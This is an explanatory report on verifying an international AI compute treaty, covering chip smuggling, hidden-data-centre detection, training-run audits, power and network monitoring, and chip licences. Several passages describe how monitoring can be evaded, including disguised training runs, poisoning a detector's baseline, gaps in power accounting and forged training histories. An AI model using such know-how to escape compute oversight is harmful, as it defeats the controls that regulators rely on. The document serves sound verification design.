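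The United States may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or pings. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

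In November 2026 Congress was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March committee version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would allow audits to be merely "periodic". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The March version also covers only chips that are exported or already abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a treaty would have to track far more chips than the bill would.

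### Export controls as a trial run

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's.

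Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It added up twelve alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total because some allegations might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000.

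The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of all diversion, though possibly anywhere from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and the facts of the Megaspeed case are disputed.

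Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. But Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Nvidia needed several rounds of visits to account for one customer's chips, even though it had its own sales records and the customer let its auditors in.

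Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that Huang knew of a government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang also said that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but he did not estimate its scale.

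Public records also provide evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in six months of government records and believes its count is almost certainly too low. An earlier survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

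Simply comparing the servers' power needs with the destination country's data centre capacity might have caught some shipments earlier. In the Supermicro case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. A treaty body that had to approve each transfer could ask where the buyer planned to install and power the servers.

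Chip smuggling is in one way harder to stop under the export controls than it would be under a treaty that included China. China never agreed to the controls, and selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers can advertise openly. Under a treaty, its own police and customs officers would be working against the trade. But smuggling is also easier to detect now, because commercial smugglers have to find customers and their advertising helps journalists find them, while a government hiding chips for its own use would not need to advertise.

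### The chips already in use

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not cover the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

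That last figure is a judgement, and it is no larger than a recent error in Epoch AI's count. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated the category by about a million. Epoch's entry also gives the total in H100-equivalents, which differs from the number of physical chips. The stock has also grown since then, with Broadcom's TPUs alone adding 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter.

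A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold only 15% of the stock, though it looked only for the largest ones. A treaty's inspectors could demand addresses from known owners, but they would have to find chips whose owners are unknown by other means. A million H100-equivalents in one place would be far too many to hide, so the practical worry is that they are spread over many smaller sites, such as a hundred data centres holding 10,000 each or ten thousand holding 100 each.

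### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of four sizes to find the size at which this equipment no longer reveals them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | An enormous site with heavy electrical equipment and a strong heat signature |
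| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a facility that fits inside a 12-metre container |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has cooling towers on a small building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 has the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of commercial buildings.

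Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A hidden site drawing 10 megawatts would be one among an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. If it drew only 0.1 megawatts, it would be one among millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone.

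The researcher Joshua Clymer tested satellite detection in 2025 with a program that classifies images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are invisible, since a program that detects half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Intelligence agencies also have better images than Clymer had. Still, the pattern fits what is known about cooling equipment.

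These results apply to data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out that a state is actively concealing a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100, which is still well above the draft's limit of 16.

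### Combining several weak methods

Several imperfect methods can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that satellite images, electricity records and sales records each have a 60% chance of exposing a certain kind of hidden site. These numbers are only an illustration. If the methods are independent, a site escapes only when all three miss it:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 93.6%.

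However, the three methods may not be independent. A small site is harder to find with any of them, and a state that hides a site well will probably guard against more than one kind of search. Suppose that half of the sites are carelessly hidden and half are well hidden, and that each method has a 95% chance of finding a site in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. Each method still finds 60% of the sites on average, but the three together find only 79%, so the share they miss rises from about 6% to 21%. Nearly all the missed sites are well hidden, and these are likely to belong to the most determined violators.

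False alarms are the other difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above a tenth of a megawatt. A method that flags 1% of innocent sites would raise 100 to 300 false alarms. If there were also five hidden sites and the method found four of them, only 1% to 4% of its alarms would be real.

A second method with the same error rate could cut the number of sites wrongly flagged to between one and three, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. Both methods might flag a hospital with large chillers and constant power use. If the search extended beyond known data centres, a 1% error rate across a million commercial buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms. Inspectors could not visit that many sites at short notice, and governments would soon tire of admitting foreign inspectors to hospitals and cold-storage warehouses.

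### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People who have worked at a hidden data centre can identify it whatever its size. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers, unlike satellites or electricity records, as very useful to international inspectors at every scale from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. Their draft agreement would protect and reward people who report violations, and the technical body would maintain confidential channels for them. Inspectors could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, the companies that sell servers, and AI researchers.

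The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends on how many people know about it. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or 63%. With 20 people, the chance is below 10% in one year and 39% over five. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening severe punishment. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would sign such a treaty only when fear of AI was widespread. That reasoning is less convincing for a country that joined under pressure, or one where reporting to foreigners counts as treason.

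States would also watch one another with national technical means, the arms control term for their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. Satellites need no permission from the country below. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from its utilities. Intercepted communications may reveal little, since the heaviest traffic in a training run stays on the data centre's internal network. Instruments that detect vibration or noise can help with underground sites, but they must be placed nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one.

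Sales records could help find even a secret government project, because its chips probably passed through an ordinary supplier at some point. International inspectors could check samples of these records without seeing every company's accounts. The records are least useful for chips smuggled before the treaty, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start mapping the black market, and any cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, before the treaty takes effect.

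## Inspecting declared data centres

Counting the chips in a declared data centre does not show inspectors what the chips are computing. The same H100 chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Inspectors could find out by examining the owner's code, data and models, but few companies or armies would let them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full design for checking a training run without seeing the code, data or models. Nobody has built the complete system, though researchers have since tested several parts of it, mostly on single chips.

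Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and a company wants to train a model with 50 billion parameters on about 1.67 trillion tokens. This takes 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the six-times rule, which is half the prohibited amount, so the company needs approval and inspectors monitor the run. The company has 10,000 H100s in its data centre and uses 1,000 of them for about six days.

### Declaring the run

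Before training starts, the company records its program, its settings, the order of its training data and the compute it expects to use. It keeps these files and gives the inspectors only a hash of each one, which is a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. The inspectors therefore learn nothing about the data, but they would notice if the company later swapped in different data.

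The company has to commit to its training data this early because a violator would want to invent an innocent history for whatever model the inspectors find on its chips. That is much harder if it must name the data before it knows which weights the inspectors will record. Shavit would also make developers generate the starting weights from a known random-number formula. Otherwise a company could report one long prohibited run as several short legal ones, each starting where the last one ended.

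Early commitment does not work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this case, and developers rely on reinforcement learning far more now than they did in 2023. A company could still commit to the tasks and the scoring program in advance and record the model's attempts as it makes them, but inspectors would have more to check afterwards.

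A company's declaration could be false, so the data centre also has to produce evidence that the company cannot easily fake. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### Recording what the chips did

In Shavit's design, the evidence comes from the chips. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, a chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them. The timing is random because an owner who knew it could load innocent weights just beforehand. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy holds only part of it, but even that part contains millions or billions of numbers that another training run is unlikely to produce. The owner must therefore show inspectors a declared training run that produces those numbers. The scheme fails if the owner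 can alter the firmware, so it depends on the chip's security.

Another approach leaves the chips alone and records the data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The owner keeps the original messages and must produce any that the inspectors select, inside a secure facility where a machine examines them without the inspectors reading them.

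Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can check that only hashes leave. The gateway also rewrites message headers and evens out the timing of messages, since either could carry a hidden signal. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost roughly a few months' salary for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

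A network gateway at the edge of the data centre makes it harder to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but it does not stop the run itself. The weights of a 50-billion-parameter model take up about 100 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A transfer of that size would stand out in the network traffic, but the weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the building would also need guards and searches. Even then, a government could use the model inside the data centre without moving it.

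### How many checks are enough

Inspectors cannot examine every chip or every record, so they take a random sample. If a violation leaves traces on a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors check *n* of them, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the chips carry traces, inspectors need about 230 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one, and about 460 for a 99% chance. If only 0.1% carry traces, they need about 2,300 checks for a 90% chance. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to network records. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand.

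The formula assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips and that the owner cannot predict which ones they will pick. It also assumes that the traces last until the inspection and that a check always recognises them. If a check recognises a trace only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks. A check can also raise a false alarm. If 1% of checks did so, 230 checks of an honest owner would produce two or three false accusations.

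The number of chips in the data centre matters a great deal, even though it does not appear in the formula, because inspectors at a larger site have to be able to catch a smaller fraction of the chips. One percent of a million chips is 10,000 chips, enough to finish a prohibited run in little more than a day. A violator can also spread the work over time. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, where a chip-day is one H100 working for one day. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 36.5 million chip-days a year, so the run would use 0.03% of them. Inspectors who checked random chip-days would need about 7,200 checks for a 90% chance of finding the run.

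Shavit used a similar calculation to estimate the size of an inspectorate. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days after it ended. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the inspectorate would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

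For the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 20 million H100-equivalents, the same formula gives about 1.5 million chip inspections a year, or 1,500 inspectors. The number is much larger because the limit is ten times lower and the world now has more chips. An agency of that size would be large but not impossible. Shavit's calculation gives this detection rate only for runs that reach twice the limit, since weights recorded before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation. A treaty body could correct for this by designing its inspections around half the legal limit.

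### Rerunning parts of the run

To show that its declaration is true, the company saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's state, at regular intervals during training. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, a computer trains the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. Shavit took this idea from Proof-of-Learning, a method devised to settle disputes over who had trained a model.

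The company would not hand over its checkpoints, so the rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that is not connected to any network. The company loads its real files, the cluster confirms that they match the declared hashes, and the inspectors learn only whether the test passed. Inspectors can also use the cluster to test the finished model's capabilities without anyone being able to copy it.

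Saving more checkpoints reduces the compute needed for reruns but takes more storage. If a company divides its run into 10,000 segments and falsifies the records for 1% of them, inspectors who rerun 230 segments have a 90% chance of finding at least one false record. The reruns use 2.3% of the original compute, and sixteen H100s could finish them in a little over a week. Each checkpoint takes up about 600 gigabytes, so the full set needs 6 petabytes. With ten times as many segments, the reruns would use only 0.23% of the original compute, but the checkpoints would need 60 petabytes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that saves fewer checkpoints and recomputes the missing ones when an auditor asks for them. The paper also studies whether sealed records of how the model changed at each step could help auditors choose which segments to rerun. Its auditors can see the model's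 state, so its methods would need further work before they could protect a company's secrets from a rival government.

Even an honest rerun rarely matches the original exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences grow over thousands of steps. The comparison therefore has to allow some error, which a cheat may be able to exploit. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, and sets the allowance by measuring how far honest results differ between types of hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires an exact match for stored data and a close match for recomputed numbers, and it checks separate blocks of the work in parallel to save time. Reproducing the chips' calculations exactly would remove part of the problem. According to *ReplayAudit*,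 a program called Hawkeye can do this on an ordinary processor for the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's chips.

Forged records are harder to detect. Researchers found ways to forge histories that the original Proof-of-Learning test would accept. A treaty violator knows more than those researchers did, because it has the true history of its model, and it may be willing to spend as much compute on the forgery as on the training. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem. Inspectors have one advantage, because the owner must commit to its records before it knows how they will be tested. The inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

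The other 9,000 chips in the example mostly run finished models, and inspectors can check inference by rerunning it too. *DiFR* (2025) offers two methods. In one, a trusted machine repeats the calculation and checks that the declared model could have produced the recorded words. The other is more precise and compares the numbers inside the model. Storing all of these would take too much space, so the data centre multiplies the long list of internal values *a* by an agreed random matrix *P* and keeps only the much shorter result,

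fingerprint = *P* × *a*.

The trusted machine computes its own fingerprint and compares it with the one the data centre saved. Unlike the first method, this requires the data centre to change its software so that it saves fingerprints.

### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

Rerunning can show that the company did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists proving a negative like this among the main challenges for AI treaties. The proposed solution is compute accounting, in which the company adds up all its verified work, compares the total with what its chips could have done, and shows that too little computing capacity was left over for a violation.

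During the six days of the example, the data centre provides about 58,500 chip-days, and the declared run uses a tenth of them. A prohibited run needs 11,700, so the company can rule one out by accounting for 80% of its capacity. Over a full year the data centre provides 3.65 million chip-days, and the company would have to account for 99.7% of them to rule out a prohibited run spread over the whole year. Ordinary repairs, idle periods and failed jobs could easily take up more than the remaining 0.3%.

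Electricity meters could help, because every calculation uses energy and the owner cannot tamper with a meter that the inspectors control. The energy that the meter records is

(declared operations × energy per operation) + (hidden operations × energy per operation) + overhead.

Inspectors want to know the number of hidden operations, but they can't calculate it from energy use alone because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured a range of 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy depends mainly on the precision of the numbers being processed, and also on their values. An owner can therefore declare work that might plausibly have used a lot of energy, do it in a way that uses less, and use the difference for undeclared work.

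Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do at the declared precision. If inspectors can confirm only the precision of the declared work, the worst case is 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. In a real test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. If inspectors also rerun the declared work to measure its energy use, the worst case falls to 34%, but only if they know the chip's clock speed, which no current method can reliably determine. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays near 100%. The worst case falls to 5.9% if inspectors can also assume that the hidden work resembles ordinary AI calculations and that the chip was never cold.

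Even the best of these figures is far from the 0.3% that the MIRI draft would require. If it held for a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the owner could hide about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year, eighteen times the draft's limit. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and do not claim that their result extends to a whole facility. The higher figures may also overstate the danger, since the least demanding hidden operations in the tests multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful. A chip fully occupied with declared work has no capacity for anything else, so inspectors could ask owners to keep their chips fully occupied. That is hard in practice, because the worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the chip's peak capacity, close to what ordinary training achieves.

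### Telling training from inference

Inspectors would have less to account for if they could tell from the outside which chips were being used for training. Under the MIRI draft, most large data centres would run existing models, so any large training run in one of them would be suspicious.

Training needs far more communication between chips than serving customers does. After each training step, the chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights, which for the 50-billion-parameter model come to about 100 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Inspectors could use this difference by limiting the connections between small groups of chips. Over a link of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take more than 13 minutes, and the roughly 400,000 steps of the example run would take ten years. The same link could carry about 600,000 words or word fragments a second to customers, even with the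 200 bytes of packaging that Cankaya and colleagues say providers add to each one.

The limit works only if each group of chips is too small to train a prohibited model by itself, yet large enough to run the models that customers want. Developers are also learning to train with less communication, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives as one reason such methods will probably be hard to defend against a determined cheat. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training a model and running it for customers, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers.

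Training also has a recognisable pattern of power use. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, about once a second. On a single chip, the moment when the weights change leaves its own mark. Four experiments in 2026 tried to detect training from such signals:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. This needs no new equipment, but an owner who controls the software could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.
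- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. The owner cannot falsify this signal without changing the work itself.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but showed the detector only permitted work. It raised an alarm at anything that looked different.
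- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data centre.

| Experiment | Tested on | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or 98% with an added rule |
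| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day for the best disguise |

These rates are impressive for one chip, but a data centre has thousands. If each of 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. That would work less well against a violator who used only a few chips at a time. Kimpson and colleagues avoid the problem by monitoring the whole building and combining a day's measurements, which cuts false alarms to about one day in a thousand. However, they have so far tested the method only on data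 from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also set off the alarm.

Disguising a training run makes it slower or less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%, and the best one in the simulated data centres required 93% more compute to reach the same result. These losses matter to a company racing to train the largest possible model, but much less near the draft's limit, where a violator with 10,000 H100s could use nearly twice the compute and still finish in less than two and a half days.

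Kimpson's detector has a different weakness. Inspectors must first record what permitted work looks like on the owner's chips. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to classify training as permitted and later miss it without any sign of a fault. In one test, hiding a minute and a half of training in half an hour of recordings made the detector miss one kind of violation. Inspectors could record on their own chips instead, but they would need to show that the patterns carry over to the owner's chips.

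These detectors cannot distinguish legal training from illegal training. A data centre permitted to carry out small training runs will set off the same alarms as one breaking the rules. The treaty body could reduce the confusion by confining permitted training to separate, closely watched halls, so that any training elsewhere would be a violation. Sorting chips this way also depends on inference being harmless, which is becoming less true.

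### Six layers of verification

Since every method can fail, inspectors would combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. Each could in principle expose a violation on its own.

| Layer | What it provides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Clearest view of what chips do | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
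| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check total compute | Can work with existing chips | Needs trusted clusters and unsolved research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
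| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | A state can act alone | Other states may not be able to confirm the findings |

The three human layers could start almost immediately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that owners could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and the 2026 experiments support that judgement. The layers are also not fully independent. For example, power accounting and rerunning both need the trusted cluster, so a flaw in it would weaken both.

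The six layers were designed for violations larger than the smallest ones the MIRI draft would prohibit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. A shorter run gives staff less time to become suspicious and leaves fewer records to find. A treaty with a higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more powerful models.

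Researchers from both leading countries have begun to work on a common list of methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues, was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Interviews and site visits seem to belong to the first, rerunning to the second, and network taps and meters to the third. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want the two countries to develop them in ways that both can trust. Joint development matters because inspectors from either country have little reason to trust a meter designed in the other.

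### Confidentiality and military sites

Giving inspectors more access also makes it easier for them to steal information, above all the model's weights. Harack and colleagues describe this tradeoff between transparency and security but think verification may be workable. Hashes, trusted clusters and optical splitters are meant to ease the tradeoff by letting inspectors test a claim without seeing the information behind it.

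Even a power meter can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. Recording less detail would reduce the risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in every 256. The facility-wide method should reveal far less about any one model, because it needs only two measurements a second and they cover the whole building.

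The trusted cluster poses a harder problem, because the owner has to load its most valuable files into a machine that a rival has helped to approve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single method of examining a chip can rule this out against a highly capable opponent. Keeping the cluster off every network helps, because a hidden flaw is of little use to a thief who cannot get the data out of the room.

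Military data centres raise the same problems with higher stakes. Exempting even 1,000 H100-equivalents would allow a prohibited run every twelve days, though an exemption would be the easiest solution politically. Shavit suggests a way to keep foreign inspectors out of the building. The inspectors would choose chips at random from the register, and the military would remove any storage devices and send the chips to a neutral site. There the inspectors would check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. If a hash needed explaining, the military would rerun the work on a trusted cluster and the inspectors would see only the result.

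States have accepted intrusive checks on weapons before. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. But inspectors can count missiles without knowing where they are aimed, while checking a military AI system requires evidence about the work it has done. The timing and amount of that work could be sensitive even if its content stayed secret, because a sudden rise in a military data centre's activity might warn a rival that an operation was under way. Inspectors could reduce this risk by delaying the release of power readings and hashes by several weeks, but a prohibited run on 10,000 chips would finish long before anyone looked at the evidence.

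## Controls built into chips and servers

An inspector or a power meter can report a prohibited training run but cannot stop it, and 10,000 H100s can finish one in little more than a day. Controls inside the chips could act sooner. A chip could require a current licence to run. It could also report on its work automatically without exposing the owner's secrets, so inspectors could visit less often. Scher and colleagues list such controls and remote shut-off among the methods their treaty body could add to on-site inspection.

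All these controls depend on digital signatures. The holder of a private key, a secret number, uses it to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. How far a state can trust a control therefore depends largely on who holds the private keys.

### Signed reports of what a chip has run

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about itself. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts needed for this. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, records which software is loaded and signs the record. An inspector with the public key can confirm that the record came from a genuine chip and that nobody has changed it.

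*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that want to extend this to whole training runs. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the owner trained the model.

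Attestation can show what software a particular chip ran, but not whether the owner has other chips, and it does not prevent the owner from running other software without a record. In early 2025, Nvidia's version also worked only within a single server, while large training runs use many servers.

A chip can report only what it can measure. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, lists FLOP, tokens, running time and the number of calls to outside tools as suitable units. But a chip cannot measure the user's purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws, where the chip cannot detect whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

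### Licences that expire

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence that the owner must keep renewing. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip then follows four steps:

1. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in its firmware.
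2. It checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
3. It records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can deliver the file by any route. Expiry is also more reliable than an order to stop, which the owner could block.

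Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use in just under seven days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete five prohibited training runs. The licence is evidence that a regulator approved the chip's use for a limited time, but it does not distinguish training from inference. A regulator could renew each licence only after inspectors verify the previous week's work.

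Longer licences are less trouble for owners but give a state more time to use its chips after it breaks with the treaty. With three-month licences, 10,000 H100s could do about 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the licences ran out, or 77 times the MIRI draft's limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licensing a number of FLOP instead of clock cycles, and an international body could halt large-scale development by withholding renewals.

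How much a chip slows down when its licence expires also matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which unlicensed chips run at 1% of their normal performance. A site with a million H100s would then still have the capacity of 10,000 running at full speed, more than enough for a prohibited run.

Two private keys need protection. Anyone who obtained the regulator's key could issue licences, and anyone who obtained the manufacturer's key could approve firmware that does not check for a licence. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, so that one stolen regulator's key would not be enough to issue one.

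### Limits on linking chips

Inspectors can make large training runs impractical by limiting the cables between groups of chips, and the chips could also limit the speed of communication between groups themselves. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comments by the US export control agency, would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group, or pod, but at less than one gigabyte per second outside it.

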